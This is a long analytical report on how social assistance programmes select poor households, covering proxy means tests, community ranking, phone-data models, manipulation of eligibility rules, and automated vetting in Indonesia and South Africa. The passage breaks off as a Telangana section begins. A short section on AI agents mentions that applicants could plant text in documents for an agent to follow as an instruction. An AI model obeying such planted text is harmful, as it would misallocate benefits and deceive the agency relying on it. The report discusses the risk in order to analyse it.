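The experiment assigned targeting methods to neighbourhoods at random, which rules out some explanations for the gap between the methods. Governments often use community targeting where the state is weak, so a comparison of existing programmes may combine the effect of the method with that of the place.

Randomisation cannot show whether consumption is the right measure of need, or what would happen if more money were at stake. A leader might not risk his reputation to get a cousin $3, and people can't learn to manipulate the selection from a single payment.

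*Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) reports a second Indonesian experiment that addresses the first of these concerns. In 2010 and 2011, the government randomly assigned 200 villages to a PMT and 100 to community selection for a programme worth almost $1,000 per household over six years. In the community villages, doubling a household's consumption reduced its odds of selection by 68 per cent, compared with 59 per cent in the $3 experiment. The community lists again matched neighbours' opinions better than the PMT lists did, and residents were more satisfied with them. A PMT simulated from the survey data would have identified low-consumption households slightly better than the communities did.

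During the COVID-19 pandemic, Indonesian villages also chose more than 8 million households for payments of up to about $186, without outside facilitators. Sumarto and colleagues found that a household with twice the consumption of another had 38 per cent lower odds of being selected. Households already receiving other assistance, including many of the poorest, were not eligible, which partly explains why the relationship was not stronger. When the researchers counted all government assistance in rural areas, the odds were 56 per cent lower.

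These results answer much of the objection about small payments, but neither programme repeated the original test exactly. In the $1,000 experiment, villagers started from a PMT list that filled about three-quarters of the places, then added and removed names. That starting list may have limited favouritism. The pandemic programme had no PMT villages for comparison.

A trial in Niger matched the Indonesian results on consumption but not on satisfaction or on local ideas of poverty. Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, randomly assigned 318 villages to a PMT, community selection or a formula for food insecurity. Recipients got about $20 a month for two years. In each village assigned to community selection, three committees of five people separately ranked the households, and the programme averaged their rankings.

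Households selected by the PMT consumed 15 per cent less per person than those selected by the committees. The programme covered 43 per cent of households. Inclusion error, measured against the poorest 43 per cent, was 39 per cent for the PMT, 42 per cent for the committees and 45 per cent for the food-insecurity formula. Paying every household would have produced an inclusion error of 57 per cent. About 85 per cent of households were below the national poverty line, so even perfect selection would have excluded almost half of the poor.

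Premand and Schnitzer found no overall difference in satisfaction between the methods, but non-recipients were less willing to see the committees used again than to see either formula used again. The proxy means test (PMT) also matched local opinion about as well as the committees did. Neighbours placed 59 per cent of the PMT's recipients among the poorest 43 per cent of households, compared with 62 per cent of the committees' recipients.

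Favouritism may explain part of the contrast with Indonesia. After adjusting for living standards, households with a member on the leaders' committee were 14 points more likely than others to be selected in that committee's ranking, and the gap was 20 points for the mixed committee of non-leaders. Averaging the three rankings reduced the advantage to about 8 points, but nearly half of those surveyed thought that committee members might try to benefit themselves.

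Other studies also find that PMTs identify households with low consumption better than community selection does. *Reaching the Poor* (Stoeffler, Mills and del Ninno, 2015) finds this in a pilot programme in Cameroon, where communities tended to choose households with few assets and little education, whatever their consumption. *Targeting Social Safety Nets* finds the same across nine programmes in the Sahel, but when the measure is food security, PMTs differ little from community selection or even random selection.

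Evidence is mixed on whether neighbours notice sudden misfortune that a formula misses. In Niger, each standard-deviation increase in reported shocks, such as droughts and illness, raised the chance of wrongful exclusion by five percentage points more under the PMT than under the committees. But in *How much do our neighbors really know?*, Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2026) asked people in Central Java to rank other members of their community and found little evidence that their knowledge reflected temporary shocks better than a formula did.

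### Selection from phone records

Mobile phone companies record when each customer calls or sends a text, whom they contact and which tower carries the signal. A machine-learning model can use patterns in these records associated with low consumption to score people whom no enumerator has visited. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study of an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan, cites 2015 work on 856 phone owners in Rwanda, in which predictions from phone records had a correlation of 0.68 with an index of the owners' assets. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) describes how Togo later used phone data and machine learning to choose recipients for Novissi, its emergency cash programme during the pandemic.

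In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) made the first direct comparison of phone data with both a PMT and community ranking. They listed about 106,000 households in the Cox's Bazar district of Bangladesh and surveyed the consumption of about 5,000. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, paid about $300 each to 22,000 households chosen with phone data.

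The phone model used 1,578 statistics about each customer, such as how often they topped up their credit and how many people they called. The PMT used 45 household traits. For the community method, 12 to 25 residents met in each of 180 neighbourhoods to identify the poorest fifth, who received about $9 each. The researchers trained the two statistical models on three-quarters of the surveyed households and tested all the methods on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. They also reran the comparison, without community meetings, on national survey and phone data from Togo.

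Each list in the table is the same size as its target group, so one figure gives both errors.

| Method | Error in Bangladesh (21% selected) | Error in Togo (29% selected) |
|---|---|---|
| PMT | 48% | 37% |
| Short scorecard of household traits | 58% | 39% |
| Phone data | 68% | 50% |
| Neighbours' private ratings | 69% | not tested |
| Community meeting | 74% | not tested |
| Area of residence | 76% | 52% |
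| Lottery | 79% | 71% |

The phone results are among the few direct measurements of a system that selects poor households without an enumerator's visit or a committee's judgement. In Bangladesh, the phone-based method missed about two-thirds of its target group. It did better in Togo, but was only slightly more accurate than choosing people by the small administrative area where they lived. Much of its accuracy there may therefore come from location, which is less informative within a single district such as Cox's Bazar. The Togo figures also exclude households without a matching phone number, while the Bangladesh test ranked them last for selection.

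Aiken and colleagues scored the same households by every method. This removes chance differences between villages, but it makes the ranking of methods less secure than in a randomised trial because the conditions favoured the PMT. The household traits it used came from the same careful survey as the consumption data, and Aiken and colleagues describe their version as a best case. The community meetings took place eight months after that survey, and residents had to identify the households with the lowest socio-economic status, which is broader than low consumption.

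A different idea of poverty does not explain the poor result for the meetings in Bangladesh. The meetings did favour widows and widowers, as in Indonesia, but they predicted households' opinions of their own standing less well than the PMT and about as well as the phone model. Neighbours' private ratings had a rank correlation of 0.32 with consumption, compared with 0.15 for the meetings. Either the public discussion lost some of what residents knew, or residents gave weight to something else.

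A model with both household traits and phone data was generally no more accurate than a model with only one of the two, and adding community rankings to the PMT did not help either. However, *Poverty Mapping* reports that in Afghanistan, phone data and survey indicators together worked better than phone data alone.

Respondents in Bangladesh were 27 percentage points more likely to be satisfied with the community process than with the phone-based one, and 35 points more likely to call it fair. The comparison is weak because the phone programme had paid far more, had done so several months earlier, and had told people almost nothing about how it chose recipients.

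### When a cheaper, less accurate method does more good

When a programme has a fixed budget, the money it spends on screening households can't go to recipients. In Bangladesh, Aiken and colleagues estimated that a PMT costs $1.25 per household screened and a community meeting $2.33, plus fixed costs. Scoring one more household with phone data costs almost nothing, but both the phone model and the PMT must be trained on a consumption survey, which cost $46,600.

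To compare the methods, Aiken and colleagues measured the benefit of a payment with the utility function

U = c^(1−σ) ÷ (1−σ), with σ = 3

where c is a household's consumption per person. With this function, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone who consumes half as much. They added up the gains for all households and divided by the gain from perfect selection at no cost.

For a $5 million programme that screens 100,000 households in Bangladesh, the proxy means test (PMT) leaves enough money for payments of $229 and phone data leaves enough for $236. The extra $7 does not make up for the phone model's mistakes. The PMT achieves 58.5 per cent of the possible gain, phone data 45.1 per cent, the community meetings 38.8 per cent and a lottery 32.6 per cent.

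In Togo, by contrast, where a programme with the same budget screened 207,000 households, phone data does better than the PMT, achieving 68.1 per cent of the possible gain compared with 65.7 per cent. The PMT's total cost in this calculation, $311,650, implies that the Bangladeshi price of $1.25 per household was used. Aiken and colleagues put the price in Togo at $4, which would widen the phone method's lead.

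The budget per household screened largely determines which method does more good. If a PMT costs $4 per household, the median in published research, phone data does more good at budgets below about $15 per household with the accuracy found in Bangladesh, and below about $51 with the accuracy found in Togo. At a budget of $15, the PMT would use more than a quarter of the money. Government cash programmes in Bangladesh typically have $10 million to $300 million and must screen 41 million households, so they have at most about $7 per household.

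Aiken and colleagues applied the two thresholds to the total cash assistance budgets of 95 countries. Under both thresholds, the PMT was better in 66 countries and phone data in 10. In the other 19, the better method depended on the threshold. These counts assume a new round of screening for each programme. A government can spread the cost by using the same PMT survey for several years, but Aiken and colleagues cite an estimate that PMT accuracy falls by nine percentage points for each year that the data age. Phone models also become less accurate as the relationship between phone use and poverty changes.

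## How officials and households respond to an eligibility rule

Many of the error rates so far come from data that people supplied before any money depended on it. Once the same questions decide who receives a benefit, families have a reason to hide assets such as a motorbike, enumerators can sell favorable answers, and mayors can win votes by getting people enrolled. The PMT's weights stay the same, but the recorded traits predict consumption less well, so the formula can be less accurate in use than in testing.

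Sometimes only the record changes, as when an official records a tiled roof as thatch. If the household then wrongly gets a place, that is an execution error. A household may also change its actual circumstances, for example by selling its television or turning down a registered job. The data are then correct, so any wrong selection is a specification error, and the family has given up something useful.

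### How an extra criterion can help a corrupt official

*Targeting with Agents* (Niehaus, Atanassova and colleagues, 2013) shows that adding indicators to an eligibility test can make targeting worse when the official who applies it is corruptible. A longer test does better in survey simulations because the extra indicators make the formula somewhat more accurate, but it is harder to enforce. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) explains that more indicators make it harder to verify who is eligible.

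A simplified example shows the steps. An official fills 200 places in a district with 200 poor households, and some ineligible households would pay him $30 for a place. An inspector checks recipients, and the official loses $100 for each violation the inspector detects. He sells a place if

b > p × F

where b is the bribe, p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty.

1. Under a short rule, only landless households qualify. The inspector can consult the land register and detects half of all violations. The expected penalty is $50, so the official refuses the $30 and follows the rule. The rule is crude, and only 120 of the 200 places go to poor households, an error of 40 per cent.
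2. The ministry adds livestock, debts and the number of working adults. If the official followed this longer rule, 140 places would go to the poor and the error would fall to 30 per cent.
3. An inspector who meets a comfortable-looking recipient now has to find out whether debts or dependants made the family eligible. He detects only a fifth of violations, so the expected penalty falls to $20 and the official accepts the bribes.
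4. Sixty non-poor households buy places and displace eligible households at random. Only 98 places now go to the poor, and the error is 51 per cent.

The longer rule would still do better than the short one if the official sold no more than 28 places. The best number of criteria therefore depends on how well inspectors can check them, which a survey simulation can't measure.

Niehaus and colleagues looked for the conditions behind this trade-off in India, where Below Poverty Line (BPL) cards give households access to subsidised food and other benefits. Using their own data on bribes and rule-breaking, they found that less eligible households paid larger bribes and were less likely to hold a card, as would be expected if the official rule made some sales riskier than others. However, *Targeting with Agents* describes both effects as weak and violations as widespread. There was at best weak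 evidence that officials broke the rules to help families whose poverty the criteria missed. The actual allocation of cards favoured the poor much less than the rules intended. These results support the model's assumptions but do not show that a shorter list of criteria would have worked better in India.

Bribery for these cards appears to have been common. BasisPoint Insight's *Bribes, Bureaucracy and the Case for a Universal Basic Income* cites a survey in which 75 per cent of respondents in the state of Karnataka reported paying a bribe for one. Joshi reports in *Karnataka's puzzle* that the state's revenue minister told the assembly that 73 to 75 per cent of the population held cards. Deccan Herald's *Weed out ineligible BPL card holders* puts the state's multidimensional poverty rate, which counts several kinds of deprivation, at 5.67 per cent in 2025. By that measure, more than nine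 in ten cardholders would not be poor. But eligibility depends on a household income below 120,000 rupees a year, so this comparison does not measure inclusion errors under the rule. The minister attributed the numbers to years of adding people without proper verification, which need not involve bribes.

### Rewritten scores in Colombia

Colombia built a national PMT in the 1990s from a census of the poor that recorded housing and other household traits. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined how many households received each score. If staff record traits honestly, the number should change gradually with the score, because families just above the eligibility cutoff are much like families just below it. An unusual number of households just on the eligible side suggests that someone has adjusted the scores.

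Camacho and Conover found that such a pile-up emerged suddenly, exactly at the cutoff, when the government released the scoring algorithm to local officials. It was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. Some local politicians had timed household interviews around elections even before the release. Björkegren and colleagues, citing the same research, report that the manipulation amounted to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. They also repeat anecdotes from that research about families who moved or hid their assets, or borrowed and lent children to change their household size.

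The pile-up of scores just below the cutoff is strong evidence that people changed scores, but it does not show how poor the beneficiaries were. Proxy means tests distinguish poorly between households near the cutoff, so some households whose scores officials lowered may have been as poor as those that qualified honestly. The timing suggests that disclosing the algorithm led to the manipulation, but the government did not release it at random, and something else may have changed in the same period.

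### Unreported televisions in Indonesia

*The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of whether households stop buying things they are asked about in a poverty census. In 2015, Indonesian enumerators interviewed 25 million households to decide who could receive benefits. The researchers randomly varied two of the questions across the country's 34 provinces. One question covered either flat-screen television ownership or the number of rooms in the home, and the other covered either active SIM cards or a modern toilet.

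Households had good reason to think their answers mattered. Officials had held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the census would determine benefits, and the government had repeated 26 of the 29 asset questions from the previous census. The final formula did not use the new questions, but the government kept that secret.

About six months later, a separate national survey asked roughly 300,000 households about all four items. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, households were 15 per cent less likely to report owning a flat-screen one. Since only about 11 per cent of households reported owning one, the gap was less than two percentage points. Retailers covering 85 to 90 per cent of the market recorded no corresponding fall in sales. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96 per cent of the decline came from under-reporting rather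 than fewer purchases. A year later, the reporting gap had disappeared. The other three questions had no detectable effect on reported ownership. Company records also showed no fall in active SIM cards, although that estimate was less precise.

Families apparently failed to report televisions they owned, even in a survey unconnected to benefits. This underreporting can also distort the data statisticians use to measure poverty and fit the next formula. The experiment could not measure lying in the poverty census because the census included the television question in only some provinces, so there were no answers from the others to compare.

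### Why the two countries may differ

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Camacho and Conover looked at recorded scores, while Banerjee and colleagues looked mainly at purchases. Changing a number on a form is easier than going without a television, and forgoing one item may barely affect a score based on 34 traits.

Secrecy probably matters too. Colombian officials had the algorithm and could see which changes would bring a household below the cutoff, whereas Indonesian households knew the questions but not the weights. Banerjee and colleagues cite an estimate that the Indonesian formula would act like a 15 per cent tax on consumption if families fully understood it, so families had a substantial incentive to respond but little idea how. Officials' incentives also differed. In Colombia, local politicians could gain votes from changed scores, while in Indonesia a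 statistics agency collected the data and other agencies chose the beneficiaries. Neither study randomly varied disclosure or local control, so these explanations are inferences.

Households may change their behaviour in other ways even if an eligibility rule has little effect on television sales. Pritadrajati (2026), in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, describes her research on Indonesian cash transfers introduced in 2005, 2008 and 2013. In the first year after the later programmes, formal employment fell by around 8 per cent and total employment by about 2 per cent. Recipients became less likely to enter formal jobs, but no more likely to leave them. She argues that this was probably because families feared a registered job would count against them in the next selection. The effects were short-lived. Formal employment also fell in Uruguay, where the rules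 explicitly tied eligibility to registered earnings.

### Choosing weights that allow for manipulation

Governments usually protect a formula by keeping it secret, and operators of machine-learning systems also refit their models as behaviour changes. Secrecy can fail suddenly. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, describe a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a digital lender's approval rule, then took $30,000 in one day. Refitting can also fail, because when people fake a trait, the next model gives it little weight. They then stop faking it, so it predicts well again and regains its weight. In a simulation designed to show the danger, the refitted rule was still switching between two bad formulas after a thousand rounds.

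Björkegren and colleagues instead choose the weights with the expected response already included. Let n be a person's natural behaviour, such as the number of calls they would make with no reward at stake, and x the behaviour that the programme observes. Each unit of x raises the payment by β, and moving away from n costs ½c(x − n)². The person gains most by choosing

x = n + β ÷ c

People therefore change a trait more when it has a large weight and is easy to change. If everyone changed it by the same amount, the programme could subtract the effect from every score and lose no accuracy. Accuracy falls when people differ in c, because the programme can't distinguish a person with a naturally high x from one who is good at raising it.

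To see how this changes the best weight, suppose that the ideal payment equals n plus unpredictable noise, and that n and 1/c vary independently, each with a variance of 1. An ordinary regression on unmanipulated data sets β to 1. Once people respond, the squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to a useful trait, and the second is the loss from uneven manipulation. The total is 1 at β = 1 and falls to its minimum of 0.29 when β is about 0.59. With several traits, the method also shifts weight towards those that are harder to change. A trait can deserve more weight if the people a programme wants to reach find manipulation easier than others do.

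The researchers tested the method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. An app recorded how they used their phones and paid them weekly. To measure how hard each behaviour was to change, the researchers first offered rewards for single actions, such as a few cents for each incoming call. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones, and texts were easier than calls. A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as one at the 10th.

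Participants were then paid according to complete formulas. One challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income. A standard formula deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. The manipulation-proof version reduced the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents but kept most of the reward for calls, at 0.542 cents. Some participants were told only what the app was predicting, while others also saw the weights and a calculator for their earnings.

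Averaged over all the challenges, the typical error in payments was as follows.

| Formula | Weights secret | Weights disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-proof | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula made it 23 per cent less accurate. The disclosed manipulation-proof formula was only 9.3 per cent less accurate than the secret standard one. People who saw the weights mostly changed their behaviour in the direction the formula rewarded, while those who knew only the target more often changed it in the wrong direction. This supports Banerjee and colleagues' view that opacity limits distortion, at least over the few weeks the challenges lasted.

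The test is good evidence that the method can work when people really respond, but it did not test poverty targeting. The phone data explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income, and for the income challenge alone the advantage of the manipulation-proof formula was too small to distinguish from chance. A government would also need to know how much of a burden it is for households to hide a cow or delay a new roof. Asking them may not be enough. In a 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues calculate that estimates of this burden from hypothetical questions would bring most of the gain for a disclosed income formula, but none for a formula that predicts intelligence.

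### What carries over to AI agents

Pritadrajati notes that researchers know little about how households respond to algorithmic eligibility decisions. Conclusions about AI agents are therefore inferences from evidence on officials, formulas and phone users.

Automation should end the sale of places at the scoring step, because software can't be bribed and an auditor can rerun a fixed formula on saved data in seconds, however many criteria it contains. But whoever records a household's livestock and debts can still sell a false entry, and each extra criterion adds an entry to sell. An AI agent that weighs documents by its own judgement is also harder to audit than a fixed formula, because an auditor has no stated weights to check its decision against. Officials may still control delivery. In Indonesia's subsidised rice programme, eligible households overall received only about a third of the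 intended subsidy, according to *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment*, and better selection alone would not have got them the rest.

Applicants can also alter what the agent reads, by editing a payslip or adding text that the agent might treat as an instruction. They do not need to see the rule if they can observe its results. *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (2020) cites research on Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, which offered discounts to customers who left an item in their basket for a day. More customers then began leaving items in their baskets. Benefit applicants could learn in the same way which answers lead to approval, especially if an AI assistant helps them compare cases. The Kenyan model suggests that this would do the most harm if only some applicants had such help, and poor families may be the least likely to have it.

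An agency can also build a bias into the software without any dishonesty, through the target it sets. Suppose that an agent estimates the probability q that an applicant is eligible. If the agency assigns a cost O to paying an ineligible applicant and a cost R to refusing an eligible one, the agent minimises expected cost by approving applicants only when

q > O ÷ (O + R)

If overpayments and wrongful refusals count equally, the agent approves anyone more likely than not to be eligible. If overpayments count nine times as much as wrongful refusals, the threshold is 90 per cent, and the agent refuses a family with an 80 per cent chance of being eligible. If the agency measures only overpayments, wrongful refusals have no weight, and the agent refuses anyone whose eligibility is in any doubt.

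Agencies have reasons to set such targets. American states face pressure to reduce payment errors in food benefits. In the Indian state of Telangana, the Pulitzer Center reports, the developer of an automated vetting system advertises savings of a few billion rupees a year from finding "leakages". Caseworkers under the same pressure may also refuse doubtful cases, but some make exceptions. Software applies the threshold to every applicant. A count of overpayments does not include wrongful refusals.

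## What national registries and automated vetting have done in practice

Some national household surveys record both what a family consumes and whether it receives a benefit, so they show how well a programme selects recipients in ordinary use. Survey simulations leave out mistakes by staff and software, and researchers observe field trials as they run. The error rate from household surveys combines everything that went wrong between the first list of households and the last payment, so it can't show which step failed. Court records and reporting on single systems often show which step failed, but they rarely show how many people were affected.

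Few of the automated systems in these cases are known to use language models. Most match records or add up weighted indicators, so any lesson for AI agents is an inference.

### Programmes compared with household surveys

*Hit and Miss* (Kidd and Athias, 2020) extended their 2019 review to 42 schemes in 25 low- and middle-income countries. They set the size of each target group equal to the number of people the programme reached, so exclusion and inclusion errors are equal and a small budget does not in itself count as an error.

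Twenty-five of the programmes and registries covered less than a quarter of the relevant population. Twelve of these had exclusion errors above 70 per cent, and five had errors above 90 per cent.

| Programme | Method | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| Bolsa Família, Brazil | Declared income, with record checks | 44% |
| Juntos, Peru | PMT | 46% |
| Poor List, Vietnam | Community-based | 49% |
| Productive Safety Net Programme, Ethiopia | Community-based | 81% |
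| Mi Bono Seguro, Guatemala | PMT | 96% |
| Vision 2020 Umurenge Programme (VUP), Rwanda | Community-based | 97% |

Kidd and Athias also give a figure of 95 per cent for VUP. They attribute much of Bolsa Família's better result to its quotas for each municipality. Results vary widely within each method, so the method a programme uses is a poor guide to how it will perform.

Some of these errors are far larger than those the formulas alone produced in the survey simulations. *Exclusion by design* (Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias, 2017) describes two further sources of error. Enumerators take short cuts and some respondents lie, and governments often wait five years or more to resurvey households. Both are execution errors, because the formula receives wrong data.

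Surveys also miss some households, which therefore have no score. According to Kidd and Athias, Pakistan's PMT survey interviewed 85 per cent of households and Indonesia's only 40 per cent.

A lottery is a useful benchmark for the highest figures. If a programme covers 5 per cent of households, choosing them at random would miss 95 per cent of the poorest 5 per cent. Kidd and Athias cite evidence that Program Keluarga Harapan, an Indonesian cash programme, missed 93 per cent of its target group, the poorest 5 per cent, which is hardly better than chance. The programme was fairly good at avoiding better-off families, since about 70 per cent of recipients were in the poorest 40 per cent of the population, compared with 40 per cent under a lottery.

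Kidd and Athias argue for universal benefits. The four universal schemes in their review missed less than 10 per cent of the people they were meant for, partly because a benefit for every child needs no estimate of anyone's income. The result shows how much exclusion a government can avoid by not selecting on poverty, if it can afford the wider programme.

In *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, which sets out the World Bank's position, Grosh and colleagues argue that small budgets explain much of the exclusion in small programmes, and that a fixed sum usually reduces poverty more when it goes mainly to poorer households. Small budgets do not explain the errors in the table, which already allow for programme size. The argument about poverty reduction is stronger, although in the African simulations described earlier a basic PMT had only a small advantage over equal payments to everyone.

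The two sides also draw different conclusions from changing incomes. Grosh and colleagues conclude that some apparent errors were correct decisions at the time. Kidd and Athias agree that families can move a long way up or down the ranking within a year or two, but they see this as a reason not to target a fixed group called "the poor" at all.

### Indonesia's single registry

Indonesia's Single National Socioeconomic Data (DTSEN) registry ranks families by estimated living standard and divides them into ten equal groups, or deciles. *BPS Sebut Angka Desil Bukan Penghasilan Absolut* (Jumar 2026) reports that it held 290.13 million individual records and 95.98 million family records in July 2026. The registry has roughly one individual record for each person in the country, so it should miss far fewer households than a survey that visited 40 per cent of them.

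Jumar (2026) notes in *Mempersoalkan Akurasi Data untuk Akses Subsidi* that the registry, DTSEN, does not directly measure each household's income or spending. Instead, the statistics agency, BPS, estimates spending with a model. BPS measures welfare by spending rather than income, according to Metro TV's *BPS Ungkap Penyebab DTSEN Tidak Gunakan Pendapatan dan Perubahan Desil* (2026). DTSEN therefore works much like a PMT applied to the whole country and should have the same weaknesses.

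Khalisha (2026) reports in *Social aid exclusion errors spur call for bigger data registry budget* that in September 2026 BPS acknowledged a 23 per cent error rate in the model. Since the model estimates household expenditure, the most natural reading is that its estimates are typically wrong by about 23 per cent. The figure would then not directly measure how many poor families miss out.

An error of that size is enough to move a family to another decile. If the logarithm of spending is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6, the fifth decile runs only from 86 per cent of median spending to the median. If the model overstates the spending of a family in that decile by 23 per cent, and ranks other families correctly, the family is placed in the sixth or seventh decile.

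If 23 per cent were instead the share of all households on the wrong side of a cutoff for the poorest 40 per cent, half of those households would be wrongly excluded and half wrongly included. The exclusion error would then be 11.5 ÷ 40, or 29 per cent. Probably more than 23 per cent of families are in the wrong decile, since a formula with an R² of 0.5 misplaces about 77 per cent of them in the joint normal model used earlier.

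Families had already been complaining. Waluyo (2026), in *Celios*, reports an economist's warning that grouping people by decile could misdirect aid and widen inequality. BPS also had to deny setting deciles to make the poverty count look lower, according to CNN Indonesia's *BPS Bersuara soal Tuduhan Manipulasi Desil Demi Turunkan Kemiskinan* (2026). In *Getting social assistance targeting right*, a column in The Jakarta Post, Maharda (2026) argues that the complaints are a reason to refine the registry rather than abandon it.

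Indonesia's social affairs ministry has explained how people can contest a decile that does not match their finances (CNN Indonesia, *Cara Sanggah Data Desil yang Tak Sesuai, Bisakah Lewat WA?*, 2026). A correction can repair an execution error, such as an out-of-date job record. It helps less when a family's record is accurate but the model overestimates their spending, which is a specification error. Kidd and colleagues found that governments using PMTs tend to limit appeals to execution errors. If people could appeal on the ground that they were poor, more than half of the intended beneficiaries would have a valid claim.

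### South Africa's automated grant

The fullest public record of automated vetting comes from South Africa, because two organisations challenged the system in court. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant in May 2020 for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves during the pandemic. The grant now pays R370 a month, about $23. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes it as the country's first large, fully digital grant programme.

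The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) looks up applicants in government databases and checks their bank accounts every month. Anyone with income above R624 in the month is ineligible. The case record covers applications, databases, bank checks, appeals and payments separately.

#### People who never applied

In April 2022, new regulations made online applications compulsory and cut the income threshold from R595 to R350. Applications fell from over 15.8 million in March to 8.1 million, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, according to the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). By these figures, SASSA approved about 69 per cent of applications in both months, so the grant lost recipients because fewer people applied, not because the checks refused a larger share. Some people who did not apply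 no longer qualified, but the totals do not show how many others were still eligible. A later settlement raised the threshold to R624.

A survey by one of the litigants gives some idea of who did not apply. Among respondents who had never received the grant in its current form, a quarter had not applied, and on average 70 per cent of these non-applicants were eligible in any given month. The Institute for Economic Justice's *IEJ SRD Exclusions Webinar Presentation* (2026) lists their reasons. About 23 per cent thought they did not qualify, 18 per cent did not know how to apply and 15 per cent had no device to apply on. The eligible non-applicants are missing households, and their exclusion is an execution error because they met the definition of need but their names never reached the system.

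#### Old records

SASSA checks applicants against databases for tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and civil registration. Both sides in the case accepted that these databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly. A person who lost a job last month may still be listed as employed, and refusing them because of that outdated record is an execution error.

The best-known estimate of wrongful rejections comes from a 2021 report by the Southern Africa Labour and Development Research Unit, which the applicants cited in court. Officials had told the researchers that the unemployment data were more than one to two years old. Because South Africans change jobs often, the researchers inferred that the system was wrongly rejecting 35 per cent of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. They did not count the people wrongly rejected, and their estimate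 is for the system as it was in 2021.

Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that, at the appeal hearing in August 2026, counsel for the applicants said database errors might wrongly exclude as many as 33 per cent of grant applicants. That is a share of all applicants, whereas the 35 per cent is a share of eligible claimants only. The court has not adopted either number as a finding.

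#### What counts as income

The bank check adds up all the money that enters an account, whatever its purpose. Suppose a woman earns R200 from odd jobs in a month, and a cousin pays R500 into her account for her to pass on to their grandmother. The bank total is R700, so her application is automatically rejected.

Whether refusing the woman was a specification error or an execution error depends on the meaning of "income". SASSA treated every deposit as income. Under that definition, the software applied the rule correctly, and the error was in the specification, which used a poor proxy for need. The High Court ruled that income means money received regularly from work, business or investments. Under that definition, the software misapplied the regulation, so the refusal was an execution error.

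The Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable available proof of what people receive. It also argued that ignoring loans and gifts could raise the cost of the grant by as much as R60 billion a year. The judge noted that SASSA had called the check a blunt instrument in its own reports. When the bank check and the databases gave different results, officials gave priority to the bank check.

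A language model that read each transaction might distinguish a monthly wage from a one-off transfer, which a total can't do. It would still need a definition of income, and the description on a transfer may not show whose money it is.

#### Appeals that repeated the check

The regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal, so the woman in the example could not have shown the tribunal a message from her cousin explaining the R500. The government conceded in the High Court that this procedure was too narrow.

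In the 2024 financial year, 98 per cent of 10 million appeals failed, according to SASSA data reported by Context. This could mean that nearly all the original refusals were correct, or that mistakes were repeated on appeal. The second explanation is a serious possibility because appeals cannot include new evidence, but the failure rate alone does not show how many refusals were wrong.

In South Africa, the government told the appeal court that people could correct the relevant database and then appeal, according to Damons (2026). The High Court had already rejected the idea that applicants should maintain the state's records. The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the appeal as an adviser to the court, argued that an automated refusal must come with reasons the applicant can understand. Without them, the applicant may not know which record or deposit to dispute.

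#### How much exclusion in total

Both sides accepted that between 10 and 15 per cent of the applicants the system approved received no payment in a given month. The government blamed early technical problems and applicants who had given outdated bank details or phone numbers.

Comparing the number of eligible people with the number of recipients gives a rough estimate of total exclusion without a survey of rejected people. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible, and Damons reports that about 8.5 million receive the grant. Even if all of them qualify, the programme excludes about 54 per cent of its target group.

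Better vetting could not have removed most of that exclusion without more money. The R33.6 billion budget for 2024/25 was enough to pay R370 a month to about 7.6 million people. The grant has no fixed number of places and does not rank applicants by need, so every eligible person who applies should get it. The High Court concluded that the government had used the online process and the checks to hold down the number of recipients. The government says both are meant to prevent fraud and payments to ineligible people.

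The Institute for Economic Justice also surveyed 900 people who had been excluded. According to accounts of the survey, between 76 and 90 per cent of exclusions in an average month were wrong. In *Understanding the systemic barriers to social assistance*, the institute attributes 80 per cent of rejections to misclassified finances. Because the survey sampled excluded people, its results describe how often refusals in that group were wrong, not what share of all eligible people the system excludes.

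#### The ruling and the appeal

In January 2025, the High Court ruled that the online-only rule, the database checks, the bank checks and the ban on new evidence were unconstitutional. It also ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the income threshold. In March, the court gave the government permission to appeal (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*).

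The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Government lawyers said the system held about 15 million people and that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". The Treasury put the cost of the wider grant at up to R139 billion a year. The court had still not ruled on 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government has extended the grant until March 2028.

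### Wrong links in Telangana and disputed weights in Jordan

The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to link records about the same person across government databases. Few of those databases share an identifier, so the software matches records by comparing names, addresses and other details. Al Jazeera's *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation supported by the Pulitzer Center, describes how the state used the results to vet families with subsidised food cards.

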